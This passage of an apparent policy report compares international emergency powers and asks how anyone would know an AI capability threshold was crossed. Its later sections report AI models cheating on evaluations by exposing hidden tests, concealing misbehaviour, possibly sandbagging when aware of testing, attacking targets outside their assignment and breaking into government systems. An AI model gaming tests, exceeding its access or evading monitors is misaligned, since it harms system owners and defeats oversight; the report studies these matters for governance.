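An outbreak report can also bring medical help, including vaccines, according to *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*. In the 2026 Ebola emergency, the WHO and Africa CDC launched a joint plan that sought $518 million for June to November, in addition to the national plans of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (Africa Global Village's *Africa CDC and WHO launch joint continental Ebola response plan* (2026)). By November donors had paid $1.3 billion, which was well short of their pledges but more than twice what the joint plan sought, though the two totals may not cover the same work.

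No one can say how much of this the determination brought in, because thousands of deaths would have attracted donors anyway. The determination probably mattered most in the first weeks, before most of those deaths.

The amended regulations give states a more definite benefit from a determination, because the WHO then has a duty to help them obtain health products. According to Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, the Director-General can review whether supplies are available and affordable, coordinate their distribution, help countries start their own production, and share the technical file on a product so that national regulators can approve it sooner. Munoz Tellez works at the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, and she regards the amendments as an achievement, though one that depends on governments carrying them out.

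A poor country therefore has a new reason to want an emergency declared. But the WHO owns no vaccine factories, and governments have agreed only that they should encourage their companies to help. Responding to the American travel ban in its *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* (2026), Africa CDC noted that scientists had identified the Bundibugyo virus nearly two decades earlier, and argued that a vaccine would probably exist by now if the virus had mainly threatened richer regions.

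### The unfinished bargain over pathogens

After southern African countries shared their Omicron data, other countries banned travel from the region, and patients there were often the last to get vaccines adapted to the variant. Poorer countries have been trying to negotiate a better exchange. When WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, they put off the part on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which is still unfinished. Under this system, countries where a dangerous new pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return they would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

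The WHO's pandemic agreement already outlines the benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production as they make it, donating at least half of that (10% of production) and reserving the rest at affordable prices. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) reports these terms. Its publisher, Rebel News, is a partisan Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. Negotiators have yet to define which manufacturers count as participating.

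The 20% target applies only to a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm. It would not have covered the Ebola epidemic of 2026, which Tedros had determined was not one. Unless negotiators add benefits for lesser emergencies, a country with a severe regional epidemic could share its virus with the world and have no claim to the 20%. The availability of millions of doses would then depend on which of two labels the Director-General chose, which would put heavy political pressure on a decision that currently changes little.

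Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026 and extended it by a year. At the September round, members were still discussing which pathogens to include, what laboratories and sequence databases should do, and whom an advisory group should report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy organisation Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. In November the members brought back Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had co-chaired the final stage of the Pandemic Agreement talks, to help lead the negotiations (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

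The African Group wants countries or regional hubs to keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need one contract with the country or hub for access, and another with the WHO to share the benefits. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic (UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*). The African proposal makes sense as a bargaining position, because a country that has put a sequence in an open database has nothing left to trade. But the proposal could slow research at the worst moment if a laboratory had to sign contracts before starting work on a vaccine.

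Members reported significant progress in the two-week round that ended on 13 November, but they did not agree on a final text (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). They have scheduled three more rounds before the Assembly meets in May 2027, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the text. Poorer states have shown that together they can hold up a treaty that richer states want, but in the meantime they share pathogens without any guaranteed return.

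### Africa declares its own emergencies

The slow response to Ebola in 2014 helped persuade African governments to create Africa CDC. The African Union made it an autonomous agency in 2022 and gave it the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security". Jean Kaseya, its head, first used this power on 13 August 2024, over mpox. Tedros, the head of the World Health Organization, declared an international emergency the next day.

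The best argument for letting a regional agency declare emergencies is that African governments do not have to wait for the World Health Organization to decide that an African epidemic matters. Many people on the continent believe that the world paid attention to Ebola in 2014 only when it threatened rich countries. A regional agency also has fewer reasons to flatter powerful governments outside its region. Africa CDC publicly opposed the American travel restrictions in May 2026, though it politely called the United States a valued partner. It had also opposed similar measures against Rwanda during a 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus.

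The African declaration may also have pushed the WHO to act on mpox, as some people believe, but the WHO's committee met only a day later, so Tedros had almost certainly convened it before Kaseya spoke. Africa CDC's public preparations may have added some pressure.

However, the legal basis is weak. The agency's statute requires close consultation with affected states but does not define a continental emergency. In 2024 the experts advising Kaseya wrote their own definition and a set of criteria in nine areas, and a different group could write different ones next time. The WHO's criteria are also vague, but states negotiated them. Two declarations a day apart can also confuse governments about whose advice to follow. The WHO could already declare an international emergency for an outbreak in a single region.

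Worsnop argued that even a milder WHO alert would lead some governments to close their borders, and a continental declaration could plausibly do the same. The biggest problem is that Africa CDC cannot pay for much of the response itself. It found $2 million of its own for Ebola in 2026, less than 0.5 per cent of the amount requested in the joint plan.

In 2026 the WHO acted first, on 17 May, and Africa CDC (2026) declared a continental emergency the next day on the advice of its expert group. Kaseya had already consulted the African Union's leadership and Tedros (Africa CDC's *Ebola Response* (2026)). The two agencies then ran the response together, as they had with mpox, with one team, one plan and one budget. This reduced the risk of conflicting advice, but it also makes it harder to tell what the second declaration added beyond political attention within Africa, though that attention may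 be worth having.

After four months, Africa CDC's experts reviewed the emergency and kept it in place, but expressed "cautious optimism" about the trend (allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* (2026)). About five weeks later, Africa CDC (2026) described the epidemic as an escalating threat and called the continent's health ministers to a meeting. The experts were right to keep the emergency in place, but too hopeful about the course of the epidemic.

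### Four tests of an emergency power

A weak state's vote in an assembly says little about whether an emergency power answers to it in practice. Four more specific questions work better, and the WHO does unevenly on them:

1. **Can the state set off the alarm?** Partly. An affected state can report an outbreak and agree to an immediate determination, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda did. A state that fears an outbreak elsewhere can only send evidence. Africa CDC gives African states a second route, but its head still makes the decision.
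2. **Can it obtain published reasons?** Mostly yes. The WHO publishes the determination and the committee's views, although committees have often explained them badly.
3. **Can it end or amend the determination?** No. An affected state can ask, and others cannot even do that formally.
4. **Does it get something from the determination?** Sometimes. It may get money and expert help, but it has no right to a fixed amount of either, and it may lose more through barriers than it gains.

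The fourth question also affects the first. Congolese and Ugandan officials agreed to a declaration in 2026 knowing that bans would probably follow. If governments expect to lose from an alarm, they will be slower to report the facts that justify it, and a quick procedure in Geneva can't make up for the delay.

A dangerous event would usually begin in a company's laboratory in the United States or China, so that country would be the "affected" state, with the right to be consulted and the most to lose from a declaration. States that build no frontier AI would be less like the Democratic Republic of the Congo than like a neighbour worried about an outbreak across the border. The WHO's rules give such neighbours the fewest rights.

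## Which other bodies act first and answer later?

Several other international bodies allow quick action and debate it afterwards. Most of them, unlike the WHO, let someone other than the person who acted stop or undo the action. How much this helps weaker states depends largely on what happens when nobody can agree, because that outcome favours whoever can block a decision.

### Ninety days on the seabed

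The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Companies explore there under contract, each sponsored by a state. According to Marine Technology (2025), every member state has a seat in the Authority's Assembly, which elects a Council of 36 states as its executive. A commission of independent experts advises the Council, and a Secretary-General runs the staff.

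The Secretary-General's emergency power comes from the Authority's exploration regulations. The regulations for polymetallic nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed, require a contractor to promptly report any incident that has caused or threatens serious harm to the marine environment. The Secretary-General must then immediately inform the Council and every member state. Until the Council acts, the Secretary-General must take whatever temporary measures are practical and reasonable. These can include an order to stop work, which the contractor must obey under its contract.

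The measures last until the Council decides what to do, for up to 90 days. The Council can replace them with its own emergency orders. Unlike the WHO's Director-General, the Secretary-General cannot extend a restriction without the Council.

Coastal states also have a right that neighbouring states lack under the WHO's rules. A coastal state that believes a contractor is likely to cause serious harm to its waters can notify the Secretary-General and give its grounds. The contractor and its sponsor can examine the evidence, but the Secretary-General must act if the grounds are clear.

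Developing countries are guaranteed at least eight seats on the Council. Six are for those with particular interests, such as landlocked, island and least developed countries, and at least two are among the four seats for mineral exporters. Developing countries also win many of the 18 seats that the Assembly fills by region.

The voting rule matters more than the number of seats. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one "chamber" can still block it. The developing states in the reserved and regional seats form one chamber, so together they can block a decision. But the biggest consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining and the biggest exporters each have a chamber of only four members, so three states in any of these chambers can block a decision.

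If the Council fails to agree, the temporary measure ends and the company can resume work. Three investor states could block agreement by opposing an emergency order. Developing states that wanted the restriction to continue would have to persuade nearly everyone. The veto helps them mainly when they oppose a measure, as some will. The small island states of Nauru and Tonga, for example, sponsor mining companies and hope to earn money from them.

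The best-known use of the power was unusual because it targeted a protest group that had no contract with the Authority. In November 2023 Greenpeace activists boarded a survey ship in the Pacific that a mining company had chartered. Michael Lodge, then the Secretary-General, issued temporary measures requiring Greenpeace to stay at least 500 metres away, on the ground that the protest itself threatened serious harm. A Dutch court ordered the activists off the ship but let them continue protesting around it. The measures were due to lapse after 90 days, in late February 2024, but the Council, which was supposed to review them, did not meet until March. A short time limit reduces the damage from a doubtful decision, but the decision may go unreviewed unless the reviewers meet before the limit expires.

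Contractors can also take disputes with the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea. Two exploration companies, NORI and TOML, recently obtained orders there in a dispute over how the Authority was investigating them. ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations, concluded that the orders preserved the Authority's supervisory role but made it subject to judicial scrutiny where procedural fairness was at stake. No such court hears cases against the WHO. The Chamber mainly protects contractors, though. A state that thinks the Secretary-General has done too little would have a harder case, because the judges may not substitute their own discretion for the Authority's.

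### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that they may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The state that requested the inspection and the state facing it cannot vote.

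Blocking a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. Absences and abstentions count in favour of the inspection, so it goes ahead if as few as eleven members decline to oppose it. The Council's ordinary decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. If a challenge inspection needed that kind of approval, 14 members could prevent it by abstaining or staying away. Instead, the accused state has half a day to find 31 members who will vote against the inspection.

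The Council's discussion cannot delay the preparations either. The Director-General of the organisation that runs the inspections must pass the request to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive, and the team can travel while the Council is still discussing the request.

This is the most favourable rule here for a small state, which can start the process without a powerful ally and needs only a modest minority to keep it going. But nobody requested an inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from the arms-control expert Paul Walker, who asked why the United States didn't request an inspection in 2018 if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to fire missiles at them. A request amounts to a public accusation against another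 government, and the voting rule doesn't reduce the consequences of making one.

It also helps that an inspection only gathers facts, so a wrongly accused state suffers a few days of intrusion. Governments would probably be less willing to let a ban on a valuable product take effect unless 31 states objected.

### Sanctions first, a hearing later

In 1999 the UN Security Council created a committee to impose sanctions on the Taliban, and later extended the sanctions to people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State. The committee has the same 15 members as the council. A state proposes a name, and the committee adds it to the list if no member objects, normally within ten working days. Every UN member must then freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry. The person gets no hearing beforehand, which is understandable because a warning would give them time to move their money.

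It was also very hard to get off the list. Until 2006, a listed person had to persuade a government to take up the case, and the whole committee had to agree to the removal, so any one member could keep someone on the list indefinitely without explaining why.

The UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets in Europe. He sued, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's regulation as it applied to him because he had had no chance to see or answer the case against him. The court ruled only on the EU's law for carrying out the UN listing, not on the listing itself. After the ruling, European governments could break EU law by obeying the Security Council.

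The court gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons and froze his assets again. A lower EU court annulled that decision too in 2010, and the European Court of Justice confirmed the result in 2013. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him.

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine petitions from people on the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the facts and arguments for the committee, which still had to agree unanimously to remove a name. In 2010 the EU court found that this fell well short of judicial review. Since the Security Council changed the rules in June 2011, a recommendation by the Ombudsperson to remove someone ends the sanctions on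 that person 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member that cannot get the others to agree may still refer the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member could use its veto.

The Security Council was under other pressure besides the Kadi case. Britain's Supreme Court struck down some of the country's own sanctions orders in January 2010, and a group of mostly European governments had been campaigning for fairer procedures. But the timing strongly suggests that the Kadi judgments mattered. The courts could not command the Security Council, but they could make its sanctions unenforceable in a large and rich part of the world. Few weaker states have courts with that leverage, though their citizens can also use the Ombudsperson.

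By 2024 the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had completed 108 cases, fewer than eight a year, and had submitted full reports to the committee in 105 of them. In the latest half-year, one person came off the list after a review and another stayed on. Most of the petitions decided so far have succeeded, and in the office's first decade the committee never overturned a recommendation to remove someone. This is impressive for a reviewer that cannot give orders. The success rate may also reflect the weakness of some early listings, and people with good cases are probably more likely to petition.

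Unlike the advice of the WHO's reviewers, the Ombudsperson's advice takes effect unless 15 governments agree to reject it. The office did similar work before and after this default began in June 2011, and the change gave it most of its influence.

A successful petition can still easily take most of a year. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information and two more in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend both stages. The committee's part then adds more time. The listing has no expiry date, and the assets stay frozen during the review. The committee publishes a short summary of its reasons for each listing, but the Ombudsperson's full reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the quality of the review. People on most other UN sanctions lists have only a weaker review procedure.

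### The EU's power to label an AI model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning roughly models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 51* also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, put a model in this class by designating it.

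The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether the argument holds. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Commission has no deadline for deciding.

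The panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" in the EU, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must contain the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission's AI Office can investigate after informing the European AI Board, on which the member states sit (European Commission's *Article 90*). Unlike the WHO's Emergency Committee, the panel can send an alert without being asked, but the Commission may decide not to act on it.

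Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers are much stronger than any the WHO has ever had, but they apply only to providers who want to do business in the EU.

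A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and if the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. This is a weak confirming review, because the body that made the decision also judges the request, and the provider cannot simply argue that the original decision was wrong. To argue that, it has to sue in the EU's courts, which can annul the designation but normally leave it in force while they consider the case.

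The six-month wait is also long for this industry. If the Commission had designated GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched, OpenAI could not have asked for a reassessment until March 2027, months after it launched Astra's successor. The wait protects the public more than the provider, since the provider's duties continue in the meantime. It matters less for models this large, because they almost certainly fall into the class automatically. The designation power mainly serves to catch models that the calculation threshold misses or that a provider has failed to report.

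For the same reason, a designation would be a poor alarm. The public would learn from it that a model belongs to a class of powerful models, but not that one of them has just become able to break into well-defended systems. Nearly every model OpenAI and its main rivals release would be in that class before anyone had asked whether it was Critical.

There is no public sign that the Commission had used either the alert or the designation power by the end of November 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for most of that year.

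The European Commission's first formal step came on 29 August 2026, when its AI Office sent providers legally binding requests for information, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluation (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October and helped write questions to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked them about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's discussions on 23 November, describes these steps and plans for further work.

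Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the EU market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. If the Act doesn't cover them, Europe's strongest power over AI doesn't apply during testing, when some of the damage has happened. Some EU governments evidently think there is a gap. Finland and Estonia called for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents, and Hungary wanted national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

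Governments outside the EU cannot request a designation or challenge one. They have a small indirect influence through the panel's experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission allows at most three of the panel's 60 members to come from any one country, and 13 members are nationals of non-EU countries. Those 13 include two Americans, one Chinese national and one Egyptian, but nobody from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Latin America. If a developer has to fix a dangerous model under the Act, users in Malawi will probably benefit too, because developers tend to sell much the same model everywhere.

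### The emergency platform that states turned down

In March 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" during a complex global shock. He meant an event that disrupts many countries and several parts of life at once, such as a severe pandemic, a breakdown in global trade or a major cyberattack. COVID-19 and the rise in food and energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine had persuaded him that the UN was too slow to bring everyone together.

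The Secretary-General would have decided when to convene the platform, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and the governments concerned. The platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others who could help. It would have run for a limited time, which the Secretary-General could have extended, and it could not have given orders to any state.

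Many governments objected even to this, including Russia and many members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. They worried that the platform might interfere in countries' internal affairs, duplicate existing bodies or bypass the organs in which states vote. The trigger was also vague, and one official would have interpreted it. These objections were reasonable, and some came from the states that a global shock would probably hurt most.

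UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of commitments, in September 2024. In it, they affirmed the Secretary-General's role in convening governments during crises but didn't mention the Emergency Platform. They only asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states, so Guterres got no new power to act first.

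Guterres asked for much less than the WHO received after SARS, but he asked in advance, with no success to point to. This fits Kreuder-Sonnen's account of how precedent helped the WHO. His proposal also gave states no way to end the platform once he had convened it. A stronger role for the General Assembly might have won over some sceptics, though probably not those who objected to any new authority for the UN.

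### The powers side by side

The table includes the WHO for comparison and applies the four tests to a state that isn't directly involved, with no outbreak, contractor, listed citizen or AI developer of its own. None of these powers lets such a state end a measure alone.

| | WHO emergency | Seabed temporary measures | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | UN terrorism sanctions | EU designation of an AI model | UN Emergency Platform, as proposed |
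|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | Director-General | Secretary-General of the Authority | Any member state, by request | Committee of 15 states, by consensus | European Commission | UN Secretary-General |
| **How fast** | No final deadline; 12 to 350 days from first alert | Immediately | Council has 12 hours to object | Normally ten working days for objections | No deadline | No deadline |
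| **Legal force** | Non-binding advice | Binds the contractor | Binds the inspected state | Binds all UN members | Binds the provider | None |
| **Lapse date** | Three months for the advice, renewable; none for the emergency | 90 days | Ends with the inspection | None | None | Fixed period, extendable |
| **Who can undo it** | Director-General | Council | 31 of the Council's 41 members, beforehand | Committee, or the Ombudsperson's advice by default | Commission or EU courts | Secretary-General |
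| **Can the state set it off?** | No, it can only send evidence | Partly, if its waters are at risk | Yes | It can propose a name | No | No |
| **Can it obtain reasons?** | Mostly | Yes, through the report to members | Yes, through the inspection report | Only a summary | Partly, since trade secrets stay private | Unclear |
| **Can it end or amend the measure?** | No | Only with others on the Council | Only with others on the Council | No | No | No |
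| **Does it get something?** | Sometimes money and expert help | Protection for its waters | Facts about the site | Little directly | Perhaps a safer model | Perhaps coordinated help |

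## Who would know that an AI threshold had been crossed?

An official can declare an emergency quickly only if somebody outside the organisation responsible has evidence of it. In an outbreak, many people have evidence, from nurses to health officials in other countries. A jump in an AI system's ability may show up only in its developer's tests. Outsiders can test the system only if the developer lets them. Otherwise they have to wait until the developer tells them or the system does something they notice.

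### What outside testers can measure

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR still could not settle on a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests that would mark its work. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

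| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

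Suppose governments had agreed on a threshold of 40 hours, one working week. By METR's standard method, the best estimate for the model is below that, though 40 hours is just inside the confidence interval. If METR discards the attempts in which the model cheated, the best estimate is well above the threshold. Governments could agree beforehand on how to count cheating, which would make the decision predictable but would not make the estimate more accurate. The cheating is also weak evidence that the model has some skill at exploiting software, since it exploited bugs in its testers' software.

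METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was reasonable for a model that seemed to be on the trend. But the trend is least reliable as evidence when capabilities have jumped, which is the situation fast declarations are meant for.

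METR's tests also have a ceiling. In May it had warned that its tasks gave unreliable readings above about 16 hours, because too few of them were long enough. A model that reaches the ceiling has shown only that it can do *at least* that much, which is enough for a determination only if the threshold lies below the ceiling. METR published its next major update on 20 November, after OpenAI had launched both GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

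The UK government's AI Security Institute produced evidence that would be easier to act on. In simulated networks, a pre-release version of Astra, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. It completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the figures show what the model can do, not what a customer would see. The institute reported them on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch. Because the institute tested a pre-release version, the UK government could have known of the danger before the launch, but other governments learned of it afterwards.

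Tests can also do damage. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise by Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular meant to keep the exercise off the internet but set it up wrongly, and the model broke into a real website that happened to share its name with the fictional target. The same OpenAI post described another accidental attack involving the British institute. An international body that ran its own tests would need to contain them at least as well as developers do, and developers have often failed.

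Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. A model that does this might behave better in a test than outside it, or do worse on purpose. Success in a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended system in a test has the ability to do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out. An official who waits for proof that a threshold has been crossed will tend to act late. Acting whenever nobody can rule out a crossing, the standard OpenAI used for Astra in August, will sometimes be a mistake, but it fits this evidence better, provided that someone can lift the measure soon afterwards.

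GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal its misbehaviour were fairly obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring caught them. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers cannot use a conventional pre-release test to settle whether a model has learned this, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

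A tester with good evidence may also be unable to publish it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to protect trade secrets, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

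### Eighty-four days in Australia

Australia builds no frontier AI, but in 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government systems without its knowledge. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, after failing to find how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent was running internally, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI has found no sign that the agent took any patient's records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so it is poor evidence about capability thresholds, but it does show how long a government can wait for information that only a developer has.

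Most of the dates in this table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Canberra) |
| 12 August | 55 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
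| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and tells the Victorian health department about a separate incident |
| 11 September | 85 | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | 89 | They confirm the flaw in the portal |
| 18 September | 92 | OpenAI tells the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales that an agent had accessed its systems |
| 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the Medicare breach |
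| 24 September | 98 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public, and OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the last of the four agencies |

As far as the documents show, nobody knew about the breach for the first 55 days. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in in July had prompted it to review billions of old test and training runs. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. A legal duty to report within a day of discovery would have removed most of that 29-day delay, but only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by the agency whose portal the agent had entered, could have led to earlier discovery.

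The government then took another nine days to get the news to the offices responsible for AI and national cybersecurity, which received it on 19 September. OpenAI had written to a public address for security tip-offs, where staff checked messages once a day. Under the International Health Regulations, every state has a contact office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Nobody has set up an equivalent for AI developers.

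The first accounts were also incomplete. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc's later article reports that the agent took login credentials as well as internal files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said contacts with the other three bodies appeared to have been "entirely normal". But five days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI said that in New South Wales a model had used login details embedded in a public crime map to retrieve system settings and logs. In Victoria, it said, agents had found an exposed key and used it to download survey totals. Marles may have had no better information than OpenAI had given him.

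Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

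OpenAI showed signs of improvement. It now monitors models in training as they work, and it had told New South Wales within 48 hours about another hack the previous week, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). The Australian government cannot check any of these statements itself.

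OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued, correctly, that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. A company can still warn a victim without one.

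Australia's response is still mostly a plan. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation itself is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to the official text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another recommendation calls for options to protect developers who disclose incidents and near misses. This would help because companies, like governments facing a disease outbreak, keep quiet when they expect disclosure to hurt them. Albanese also promised a new regulator and independent evaluation of frontier models (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*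 (2026)), but he does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. The government has not published the review's findings.

### Reports of harm and reports of ability

Some governments already require developers to report incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in Europe, the United States and China. The table adds some details from the laws.

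| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, other periods for other harms |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
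| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still show in another way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay reporting.

These rules might not have helped Australia. The Medicare breach probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's five-day limit fits the facts better, but the Act may not cover a model still in training, and the report would have gone to the EU, not Australia. California officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal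 government and other state agencies, but the law does not provide for telling a foreign government, even one whose systems an agent has entered. Only the EU's rules provide for sending information to other countries, and only to EU members.

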